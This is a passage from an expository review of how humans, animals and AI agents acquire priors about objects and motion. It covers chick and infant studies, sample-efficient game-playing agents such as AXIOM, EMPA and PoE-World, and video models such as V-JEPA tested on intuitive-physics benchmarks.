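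The chicks in the second experiment might simply have gone to the place where they last saw their companion. That habit would lead them to the same screen, whatever they expected to find there. The sliding-screen test rules out this habit in the first group, because the object in that test disappeared in the middle of the room, but the chicks from the teleporting world did not take the test.

Chicks still depend on experience. Earlier work cited by Wood and colleagues found that chicks became worse at finding hidden objects when they were raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place. Chicks also need to see objects move slowly and continuously before they can recognise them properly.

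The expectation may even be learned before hatching. Waves of activity sweep across the retina of an unhatched chick, and each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves train the visual system to expect connected things that move continuously. If they are right, the chick's prior comes partly from data its own body generated.

The experiments show that a brain can develop the expectation without ever seeing one thing pass behind another. The same waves occur in mammals, so something similar could happen in humans. But a chick has to follow its mother almost as soon as it hatches, while a human infant can't go anywhere for months and has plenty of time to learn by watching. Natural selection may therefore have favored an inborn expectation more strongly in chicks.

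Older humans, at least, can set these principles aside. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, showed animations to adults and to children aged four to six. In some, for example, an object went behind one screen and turned up behind another. After only four or six examples, both groups tended to predict that new objects would do the same. They were more cautious in situations that differed more from the examples.

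The chicks, by contrast, did not change their behaviour after thousands of such events. However, people know that animations can show impossible things, and some adults said that there was an underground passage or that someone had edited the video. The chicks had never known any world except the one shown on the walls. The tasks also differed, as Liu and Xu asked for a prediction, while Wood and colleagues measured where a chick went to find its companion.

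### Gravity in orbit

Infants seem to acquire the Newtonian prior later than the object prior. *Early knowledge of object motion* reports experiments from the early 1990s in which six-month-olds expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path. But infants of four and six months showed no sign of expecting it to keep moving smoothly in the same direction. This second expectation was only beginning to appear at eight to ten months, and it was still weaker than the first.

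Adults rely on an expectation about gravity when they catch a ball. For *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?* (2001), Joseph McIntyre and colleagues had astronauts on a space shuttle catch a ball that a device launched towards them from above. On Earth the ball would have sped up as it fell, but in orbit it moved at a constant speed. The astronauts started their catching movements too early, as though they expected gravity to speed it up.

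Suppose a ball is half a metre from the hand and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. It will arrive in 0.25 seconds without gravity and in about 0.18 with it, so a weightless catcher who expects gravity will be ready about 0.07 seconds too soon. Vision alone could not easily cause this error, because the astronauts could see the ball's position and speed, and the eyes are poor at judging acceleration. The experiment shows that the brain uses more than visual information to time the catch, but not that the extra information is inborn, since the astronauts had spent decades on Earth.

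### Impetus errors and the noisy Newton reply

People often get Newton's laws wrong when they answer questions about motion. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a spiral tube lying flat on a table. The ball should go straight, but about half of the students drew a path that kept curving. Many people also say that a ball dropped by someone walking will fall straight down, although it keeps moving forward as it falls.

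McCloskey argued that people hold a theory much like the medieval theory of impetus, in which an object set in motion gains an internal force that keeps it going and gradually runs out. A curved tube gives a ball a curved impetus. This prior differs from the Newtonian one, which predicts the next position as 2x(t) − x(t−1) and so always predicts a straight line, whatever the ball did before the last two frames. To continue a curve, a learner has to use at least three past positions.

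In *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, Adam Sanborn, Vikash Mansinghka and Thomas Griffiths (2013) proposed that people apply the correct laws of physics to uncertain perceptions, an idea known as "noisy Newton". When a moving ball hits a stationary one, people tend to judge the first ball to be heavier, even if the masses are equal. Psychologists had taken this as a sign that people use crude rules of thumb.

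Suppose ball A, moving at 10 centimetres per second, hits a stationary ball B. Afterwards A moves at 2 and B at 8. Because momentum is conserved,

mass of A / mass of B = (speed gained by B) / (speed lost by A) = 8 / (10 − 2) = 1

Suppose a viewer measures speeds imprecisely and has a prior that slow speeds are more common. The viewer will underestimate high speeds most, and might see a speed of 10 as 9 and a speed of 8 as 7.5. The same law then gives 7.5 / (9 − 2), or about 1.07, so ball A seems 7 per cent heavier. The viewer has the physics right, and the error comes from combining a reasonable prior about speed with poor measurements.

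Noisy perception cannot explain the spiral tube errors so easily. It would scatter people's drawings on both sides of the straight path, but the students' errors curved the same way as the tube. These errors may arise partly because drawing a path uses different knowledge from watching one. Mary Kaiser and colleagues found in 1985 that people who saw animations of a ball leaving a curved tube mostly recognised the straight path as the natural one. Noisy Newton therefore explains what people see and do more convincingly than what they say about physics, and seeing and doing matter more for an agent learning to act.

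### Learned priors about the effects of action

Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert (2004) tested whether people learn a prior over what their own movements will do. In *Bayesian Integration in Sensorimotor Learning*, people reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor stood for the fingertip, but on each reach the computer shifted it sideways by a random distance, averaging 1 centimetre with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. Halfway through the reach, the cursor either appeared briefly, sharp or blurred, or did not appear at all. People had to correct for the shift to finish on the target.

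The best estimate of the shift combines the glimpse with the average of past shifts:

estimate = (σ_g² × 1 cm + σ_p² × x) / (σ_g² + σ_p²)

Here x is the shift that the person seems to see, σ_g is the uncertainty of the glimpse, and σ_p is the spread of past shifts, 0.5 centimetres. Suppose a person seems to see a shift of 2 centimetres:

| Uncertainty of the glimpse | Weight on past shifts | Best estimate of the shift |
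|---|---|---|
| 0.25 cm | 20% | 1.8 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 50% | 1.5 cm |
| 1 cm | 80% | 1.2 cm |
| No glimpse | 100% | 1 cm |

People behaved much as the formula predicts. The more blurred the glimpse, the closer their corrections were to 1 centimetre. If the glimpse is as uncertain as the prior, combining them reduces the typical error from 0.5 centimetres to about 0.35. The ball chasers in virtual reality showed the same pattern when they relied more on normal gravity after the ball had disappeared. But Körding and Wolpert's volunteers learned to expect the cursor to be 1 centimetre off by practising in the laboratory, and were not born with this prior.

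That prior covered the size of one kind of shift. Daniel Braun and colleagues (2009), in *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, found that people can also learn what kind of change to expect. Volunteers moved a cursor by hand while a computer rotated the cursor's direction relative to the hand's. With a 60-degree rotation, for example, pushing the hand straight ahead sent the cursor off at 60 degrees. One group practised with rotations that kept changing at random, so they could never master any one of them. Rotations to the left and right balanced out, so the average rotation was zero.

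When these people later faced a constant rotation, they learned it faster than people who had practised without rotations, and faster than a group whose practice had combined rotation with random stretching and skewing. Learning to correct for a rotation in one direction usually makes the opposite one harder to learn, but their random practice greatly reduced this effect. In a version with three-dimensional movements, people who met an unfamiliar change first tried corrections of the kind they had practised.

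The advantage makes sense if practice had narrowed the volunteers' hypotheses. A general linear link between hand and cursor on a flat surface has four unknown numbers. Each reach reveals two of them, so without noise a learner needs two reaches in different directions. A rotation has only one unknown number, its angle, so one reach is enough. The volunteers had in effect learned that only the angle would change, which is a prior over control mappings.

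People can also learn such priors from ordinary life. In *Computer Use Changes Generalization of Movement Learning*, Kunlin Wei and colleagues (2014) compared computer users with people of similar age and education who had never used a computer. Both groups learned an altered link between hand and cursor equally fast, but those without computer experience applied less of what they had learned to movements in other directions. After two weeks of intensive computer training, the difference was gone.

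## How much experience do built-in priors save an agent that learns by acting?

Computer users have expectations about cursors that other people lack, and anyone who starts an unfamiliar video game brings many more priors to it. Researchers can estimate how much such priors help players by altering a game so that the priors are no longer useful. They can also build similar assumptions into an artificial agent and count how many fewer steps it needs to learn.

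### Games that hide their clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, began by having people play, without instructions, a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 action inputs. Another 40 played the same game with new textures, so that nothing looked like a ladder or a princess, and took about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. The curiosity-driven agent of Pathak and colleagues needed about 4 million inputs for either version, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original textures and 600 times as many as they needed with the new ones.

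The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
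| Textures hid which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures hid the surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues were missing | 20 | 40 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that visibly distinct things are worth exploring, followed by the prior that things that look alike behave alike. They rank both above knowledge of what particular objects are and do, and note that infants acquire these priors in roughly the same order.

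The totals make the ranking look more secure than it is, because the researchers added the decoys to a game that already had plain blocks, and the varied textures to one that already hid the surfaces. Plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and the decoys another 3.4. Hidden surfaces added 2.9 minutes, and the varied textures another 2.9. The four effects are therefore of similar size. If they simply added up, the game without any clues would take 13.5 minutes. It took 20, which suggests that people who lose one clue partly make up for it with the others.

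These experiments also don't test the object prior as persistence, cohesion and contact, since no object broke apart or vanished behind a screen. Two other versions dealt more directly with the game's physics and the effects of actions. When the researchers turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, people took about 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. Players seem to have corrected these expectations fairly quickly, perhaps because every key press gave them evidence.

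Dubey and colleagues ran the curiosity-driven agent on altered versions of the small game to check whether the changes had simply made the game harder to see. The agent did about equally well on all of them except the one where similar things looked different, which took it nearly twice as long. They attribute the slowdown to the agent's convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image alike and so has a built-in similarity prior.

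Priors can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a visible princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### An agent with objects and simple motions built in

Heins and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, built assumptions about objects and motion into an agent that learns from pixels. It uses no neural networks. Instead, it has four mixture models, which explain data as coming from several clusters and estimate which cluster each piece of data belongs to:

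1. The first model divides the picture into objects. It describes each object by its position, colour, width and height, and assigns each pixel to the object that best accounts for the pixel's place and colour.
2. The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one red square applies to other red squares.
3. The third is a library of motions that all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule that gives an object's next state from its present one.
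4. The fourth learns when each motion applies. It relates an object's type, position and speed, the nearest other object and the agent's action to the motion and reward that follow.

Suppose a ball has position x and velocity v. In free flight, x becomes x + v and v stays the same. When the ball hits a wall, v becomes −v. Both rules are linear, so the agent can describe a path with sharp corners by switching between them, which avoids the trouble that smooth networks have with collisions. A third rule, in which x becomes x + 2 and v becomes 0, describes a cursor that stops when the player releases the key. AXIOM therefore assumes that a fairly small set of simple motions will cover what happens, not that everything has momentum. It also assumes that an object's nearest neighbour is the one that matters.

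As it plays, the agent adds a cluster to a model when no existing cluster explains a new observation well enough, so a single bounce can create a rule for bouncing. Every 500 frames, it also tries to merge clusters in the fourth model, and keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts rewards and motions at least as well. For example, if the agent has lost a point each time a ball reached the bottom of the screen, at three different places, merging the three clusters gives it a rule that also covers the places in between.

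To choose an action, AXIOM simulates up to 512 action sequences, each 32 steps long. It scores each one by its predicted reward plus a bonus for how much the agent would learn about its fourth model. It takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again.

### What AXIOM gained in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they designed with the help of a language model. The games all have single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and interact only occasionally, so they closely match AXIOM's assumptions. They compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, an agent that learns from pixels which actions are valuable and has no world model for planning. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game. The table gives the total reward over all 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

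| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without the learning bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
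| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

The full version of AXIOM beat both other agents on six games and tied with one of them on two more. The paper describes it as at least equal in every game, but in these figures it scored lower than both on Cross and Drive. The differences on Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs.

AXIOM's largest advantages were on Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions to collect some things and avoid others. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers turned off merging, which lets the agent apply what it learned in one place to other places. Merging is much like the assumption on the grid that an action has the same effect everywhere. Dividing the picture into objects was less useful without merging.

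The learning bonus lowered the total reward in eight of the ten games because it encouraged the agent to repeat informative collisions that lost points. But a higher total doesn't always mean better learning. In Cross, where the player has to cross a busy road, the agent without the bonus scored −7 because it stopped trying after a few collisions.

Heins and colleagues also gave the other agents 100,000 steps on two of the games. On Hunt, BBF eventually did about as well as AXIOM had after 10,000 steps, so AXIOM's assumptions saved roughly nine-tenths of the experience. DreamerV3 made no progress. On Gold, both agents learned but levelled off below AXIOM. These savings are considerable, but both games fit AXIOM's assumptions unusually well.

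### World models written as rules

An agent can learn from even less experience if it assumes that a game follows rules of a known form. The best-known early example is EMPA. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games. Each of EMPA's hypotheses is a description of the game in a small programming language. The description lists the kinds of object, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch and how the game ends. In these descriptions, things change only on contact, apart from ordinary movement.

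Even with ten kinds of object, more than 3.6 × 10^37 descriptions are possible. But the natural logarithm of that number is only about 86, so by the bound used for the grid, about 1,800 independent examples would be enough to choose among the descriptions, provided one description was exactly right. EMPA also chooses its own examples, by planning to bring together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch.

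Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency by how many levels a player completed and in how few steps. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a widely used deep-learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player must fetch a key and reach an exit while avoiding fast-moving creatures. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps, while DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four of the five levels and never won the fifth.

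But EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their locations instead of pixels, and the researchers had written the games in the same language as its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't regard DDQN as a proper baseline. They use the gap between DDQN and EMPA to estimate how much human-like knowledge could help.

The object knowledge also wasn't enough by itself. EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN when it explored mostly at random or when parts of its planner were removed. Much of the value of knowing that contact matters came from using that knowledge to choose what to try next.

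### Language models that write the rules

Newer systems have a language model write the world model as ordinary computer code. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of short programs, each covering one regularity. The system multiplies the programs' predictions together:

p(next state) ∝ Π_i p_i(next state)^θ_i

Here p_i is the prediction of program i, and θ_i is a weight that the system fits to the data. Suppose one program gives an 80 per cent chance that pressing "left" moves the player left and a 20 per cent chance that the player stays put. A second program, about walls, gives 10 and 90 per cent. If the weights are 1 and 2, the scores are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for moving and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 for staying. Scaled to sum to 1, these give a 95 per cent chance of staying. The system deletes programs whose weights fall too low, so it can discard one bad rule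 without rewriting the rest.

The agent started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames per game and then trained for at most 3,000 steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a world model. Pong scores range from −21 to a perfect 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, any score above zero means the agent got the first key.

| Agent | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
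|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, which writes one large program | −17.0 | 0 |
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake PoE-World at Pong. But PoE-World lost at Pong by a wide margin, and the researchers had to correct the object detector by hand for each game.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the system also learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. The planner succeeded in five of nine attempts with these constraints and two of nine without. The accuracy of the model's next-step predictions hardly changed, from 30 to 31 per cent, so this usual measure was a poor guide to how well the system could act, as it was for the robot arm that failed to lift a cube.

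Later systems differ on whether to use one program or many. *One Life to Learn* (2025) also combines weighted programs. In most of its test scenarios in Crafter, it identified the true next state better than an adapted version of PoE-World. *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses a single program for Atari games, with rules explicitly ranked by priority.

In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program that chooses actions directly, without a world model, and revises it after each episode. On all six Atari games tested, the best program scored higher than WorldCoder's agent and higher than PPO did after 100,000 steps. After 20 million steps, PPO was ahead on three games and still behind on the other three.

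One of the programs for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After seeing a record of the play, the language model changed the target to

predicted height = current height + 5 × change in height per step

It also allowed the paddle less slack, and the score rose from −8 to 18 in the next episode. The new target relies on the Newtonian assumption that the ball will keep its velocity. Here the assumption was part of a rule for acting rather than a world model, and the whole process took 25,312 steps of play. However, the system received each object's velocity as an input, and the researchers instructed the language model to aim for where things are going instead of where they are.

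On six of ten simulated robot tasks, programs of this kind also scored higher than a planner that used the true simulator. This shows that even a perfect forward model doesn't guarantee good actions, though the planner may not have been very good.

### What happens when the game changes

An agent that has learned how a game works should cope when the game changes. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues conjectured that someone who plays the Atari game Frostbite well could switch to a new goal with little or no further learning. They thought switching goals this easily required a model of the game that a player could combine with any goal.

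In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues tested a similar idea with Schema Networks, which learn local rules of cause and effect between objects. They trained an agent on the game Breakout, then changed the layout, for example by raising the paddle or adding a wall. The Schema Networks agent kept playing well without retraining, while a standard deep-learning agent did much worse. Schema Networks received a description of the objects, as EMPA did later, so they did not have to find them in the pixels.

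Piriyakulkij and colleagues found a similar result for rearranged games. PoE-World scored −13.7 in a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, only slightly worse than in the normal game. It still got the key in a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new map and more enemies. It had seen no demonstration of either altered game. Each of its rules applies to a kind of object, so adding more objects does not require new rules.

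Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of Flappy Bird, in which the player flaps to keep a bird between pipes. Their programs survived stronger gravity, air resistance and a narrower gap without changes. In five cases where a program failed, the researchers kept its structure and refitted only its numbers, which restored full survival in three cases and improved the other two. Refitting could not fix a program when gravity pointed upwards, because that required a different structure. An agent with a prior over numbers can therefore adapt quickly to a new strength of gravity, but to adapt to a new direction it needs a prior that also allows for other structures.

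Heins and colleagues changed the appearance of the objects halfway through the 10,000 steps. AXIOM did well when the shapes changed, but when the colours changed it treated familiar objects as new types, and its reward often fell before recovering. Making AXIOM ignore colour prevented this in some games, but not in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects have the same shape. DreamerV3 responded much as AXIOM did, and BBF was hardly affected by either change, perhaps because it had learned too little by then to lose much. The test therefore gives no evidence that built-in objects make an agent more robust to new appearances.

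### Human-level Atari without objects

The strongest evidence against the need for object priors comes from Atari 100k, the 26-game benchmark also used to evaluate OC-STORM. An agent makes 100,000 decisions per game, each lasting four frames, which is about 1 hour and 51 minutes of play at 60 frames per second. A score of 100 matches a human tester who had about two hours of practice.

Agents without built-in objects had passed that level by 2021, when Weirui Ye and colleagues reported a mean of 194 and a median of 109 for EfficientZero, which learns a world model from pixels and uses it to search for good actions. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reported a mean of about 225 and a median of about 92 for BBF. Both means are well above OC-STORM's, which was about 135. An agent can therefore learn many Atari games in two hours without a built-in assumption that the world consists of objects.

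These agents have other priors. Their convolutional networks treat similar patches alike, as the agent in Dubey's experiment did. They train on slightly shifted copies of each image, which teaches them to act the same way when the picture shifts slightly. Researchers have also spent years adjusting such agents to the same Atari games.

The results also give little information about the first few minutes of play. BBF had learned almost nothing on the games Gold and Hunt after 10,000 steps, when AXIOM was already doing well. Tsividis and colleagues report that people also often become competent within minutes. Object priors may therefore matter most when an agent has thousands of steps rather than hundreds of thousands. But BBF may have started slowly partly because Heins and colleagues kept most of its published settings, which its designers had chosen for ten times as many steps.

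### What a fair comparison has to count

The apparent saving depends heavily on which agent is used for comparison. The Pong program by Ahmed and colleagues took 25,312 steps, while the best PPO agent took 20 million, about 790 times as many. But EfficientZero scored about 20 at Pong within its 100,000 decisions. Compared with EfficientZero, the saving is at most about fourfold, or sixteenfold if the 25,312 steps were single frames rather than decisions.

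The scoring method also matters. Ahmed and colleagues report the best episode in each run, although 72 per cent of their Atari episodes scored below the best one up to that point. A fair test would save the best program, measure its average score on new episodes, and do the same for the other agents.

A comparison should also include experience from before the test. Let n be the number of steps an agent takes in a new game, T the steps its designers spent on tuning for that game, and P the experience behind components that N games share, such as a vision network. The experience per game is then

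n + T + P/N

Suppose an agent learns a game in 10,000 steps, but its designers first tried 20 settings for 10,000 steps each. The total is 210,000 steps, more than twice what a generic agent with fixed settings uses on Atari 100k. If the same settings work for 100 games, the tuning adds only 2,000 steps per game. AXIOM, for example, scored higher in nine of the ten games when the researchers manually set the distance at which objects interact, but they had to tune this distance to the game, so they reported this version separately.

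Experience from pretraining is harder to count because text and video aren't measured in game steps. A language model that writes code for Pong has very likely read about Pong, and such knowledge can mislead. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge included an ability to fire bullets, which the game doesn't have. The choice of language model also affects the results. PoE-World scored −12.3 at Pong in its designers' tests and −17 when Ahmed and colleagues ran it with a different setup.

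People learn a new game far faster than the curiosity-driven agent, but the agent had far less total experience. Dubey's players made about 50 inputs a second, and at that rate the agent's 4 million inputs amount to about 22 hours of play. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours. The comparison therefore measures how useful earlier experience and evolution are for a new game, and can't show that people learn more from each hour of life.

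Agents compared to measure the value of a prior should receive the same input features. If one agent receives a list of objects with their velocities, the other should receive it too, or the test will mix the value of assuming that the world contains objects with the difficulty of finding them. When researchers add a prior to an existing agent, as with OC-STORM, they should tune the versions with and without it equally. Someone other than the agent's designers should choose the games, as with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Some games should violate the prior, for example with objects that merge or act at a distance, because a test in which the prior is always true can measure only how much experience it saves.

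## Can the assumptions be learned by watching video?

AXIOM and EMPA learned quickly because their designers had built objects and simple rules of motion into them. A network might instead learn the same regularities from video, since the internet has millions of hours of footage showing things like cups staying on tables and balls rolling behind sofas. An agent could then start acting with these expectations already learned.

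### Predicting features instead of pixels

The best-studied attempt is V-JEPA, a family of networks from Meta. The name stands for video joint-embedding predictive architecture. Training works as follows:

1. The program cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them, typically a large region of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into features, which are lists of numbers.
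3. A predictor estimates the features of the hidden blocks from those of the visible ones.
4. A second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, processes the full clip and supplies the true features.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the estimated and true features.

The slow second encoder helps to prevent the failure in which a network makes prediction trivial by giving every image the same features.

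A network that predicts pixels must predict the position of every leaf on a tree. V-JEPA predicts features instead, and these can omit the leaves, because including them would only make prediction harder. Unlike an inverse model's training, V-JEPA's training encourages the features to include a ball that rolls by itself, because the ball's path is predictable.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA with a version of the violation-of-expectation method used with infants, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They gave the network the start of a video, had it predict the features of the next frames, and used the prediction error as the measure of surprise. Each test used two matching videos, such as one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out, and one in which it vanishes there. The network got a pair right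 if its average error was higher for the impossible video, for example 0.34 against 0.30 for the possible one. Guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right.

V-JEPA got 98 per cent of pairs right on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes. It got 66 per cent on another benchmark, GRASP, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which is modelled on infant experiments. VideoMAEv2, a network trained to reconstruct hidden pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video.

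Garrido and colleagues also trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on tutorial videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks:

| Property | Benchmark | Trained on video | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72% | 53% |
| Unsupported things fall | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

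The network showed no reliable gain for solidity or collisions on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. It therefore did best on how single objects behave and worst on how objects affect one another. On the grid, however, the contact assumption reduced the amount of data needed more than any other.

The amount of video seemed to matter little. A network trained on only 128 hours scored over 70 per cent on every property tested. But the researchers kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through each hour about 2,000 times, which no infant does. The kind of video mattered more, and a network trained on short clips of people handling objects scored close to chance.

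The advantage over pixel prediction is less certain than it first appeared. Cosmos, a video generator, predicts a compressed form of the picture and can redraw the pixels from it. *Back to the Features* (2025) reports that Cosmos scored 98 to 100 per cent in all three IntPhys categories. A Cosmos model of the same size scored 85 per cent in another evaluation, so the scoring procedure seems to make a large difference.

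### What happens when objects stay hidden for longer

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer occlusions. Its 1,416 videos last about ten seconds each and come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on only when there is no brick, so a network can't succeed by preferring one kind of path.

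| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% | 55% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% | 56% |
| Cosmos | 85% | 49% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% | 53% |
| People | – | 96% | 92% |

The networks' scores in the first two columns are the best from several settings, which makes the networks look better. Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory is one reason for the drop, because V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time.

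Other researchers have tested networks on IntPhys 2 with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's features using labelled examples of possible and impossible events. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of 55 to 68 per cent with this method. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a probe that could compare different moments reached 78 per cent with V-JEPA 2 and 76 per cent with VideoMAE, which predicts pixels. Both scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test was very small.

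Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested more directly what V-JEPA 2 predicts about a hidden object. They hid the region a moving ball was about to cross, had the network predict the features there, and checked whether the prediction was closer to the features of the scene with the ball or without it. At first it was closer to the scene with the ball in 92 per cent of cases, but about a quarter of a second later it was in none. The network did better with a ball that had stopped before it disappeared, but from half a second on, its prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in only 41 per cent of cases. When the researchers also hid 90 per cent of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, one of the three sizes of network continued to predict the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

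Three and a half seconds after a box closed over the ball, the encoder's features still showed what was inside, so the encoder was not the problem. The predictor had access to those features, but half a second after the box closed, its output showed the ball in only 2 per cent of scenes.

Xie and Alanwar then trained the networks further on ordinary video, and the result depended on what they hid. With masks that hid a region for the whole clip, the network learned to continue a hidden ball's movement for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. When they added masks that hid a region from some moment until the end of the clip, the network mostly predicted that the ball had stopped where it was last visible. Both predictions imply that the ball persists, but only the first implies that it keeps its velocity. The choice of mask therefore acts as a prior, even without explicit rules about objects or motion.

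After 3,000 steps of training on artificial scenes with balls in boxes, the predictor's output favoured the ball's presence in every test scene of this kind and in 85 to 97 per cent of scenes with natural backgrounds. The network's IntPhys score rose from 84 to 93 per cent. But similar training without hidden balls in boxes raised the score to 94 per cent, and training in which objects jumped to random places in every frame raised it to 89. A high IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned that hidden objects persist.

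Surprise can also be misleading. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform, where it should stop, or an opening, which it should fall through. In both cases, V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. Stopping seems to have been harder to predict than falling, whether or not it was physically possible. Researchers who study infants have similar difficulty separating surprise from a preference for certain kinds of movement.

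### Video from children's heads

V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, which would take about 170 years to watch at 16 hours a day. Two groups of researchers tried training models on something closer to a child's experience.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. They describe this as 0.01 per cent of the data used to train the leading models, but it is closer to 0.03 per cent of the 1.73 million hours they give for V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2, their network scored 50 per cent, V-JEPA 2 scored 52, and the network that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54.

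Changing the data brought no large gain. But even the network with the most data scored close to chance, so the test can't show whether a child's view is a better or worse source than the internet. The recordings also cover only about two hours a week of each child's life. Su and colleagues suspect that what's missing is the child's own movement, which video records only indirectly.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a new design, the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM). "Zero-shot" means the model performs tasks without labelled examples of them. ZWM is based on three principles.

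**Separating appearance from motion.** The network receives one complete frame and a tenth of the next, taken less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The visible tenth is about 102 of 1,024 patches, too few to show what things look like, so the network has to take appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out how everything moved.

Once the network is trained, a program alters the input slightly and compares the network's predictions with and without the alteration. For example, it can shift one patch of a cup. If the handle and rim also move in the prediction but the table doesn't, the program groups the handle, rim and patch as one object.

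The program uses such comparisons to find where each point in a picture has moved. It applies the same method to images from two side-by-side cameras to judge depth, and to imagined movements to separate objects.

Aw and colleagues trained one version on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children and another on 132 hours from a single child. The 34-child version judged which of two points was further away with over 90 per cent accuracy. It separated objects about as well as some networks trained on labelled pictures. In a test of physical understanding, a hand pushed, lifted or let go of things, and the network had to predict the result from the first frame and the hand's new position. Its predictions were nearly perfect in most of the test's five categories. The single-child version did about as well on most tasks.

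The two studies are easier to compare side by side:

| | Su and colleagues | Aw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children's video | 472 hours, three children | 868 hours, 34 children, or 132 hours, one child |
| What the network predicts | Features of hidden regions | Pixels of the next frame |
| Test of physics | Objects that are often out of sight | A visible hand moving visible objects |
| Result | 50%, where chance is 50% | Near 100% in most categories |

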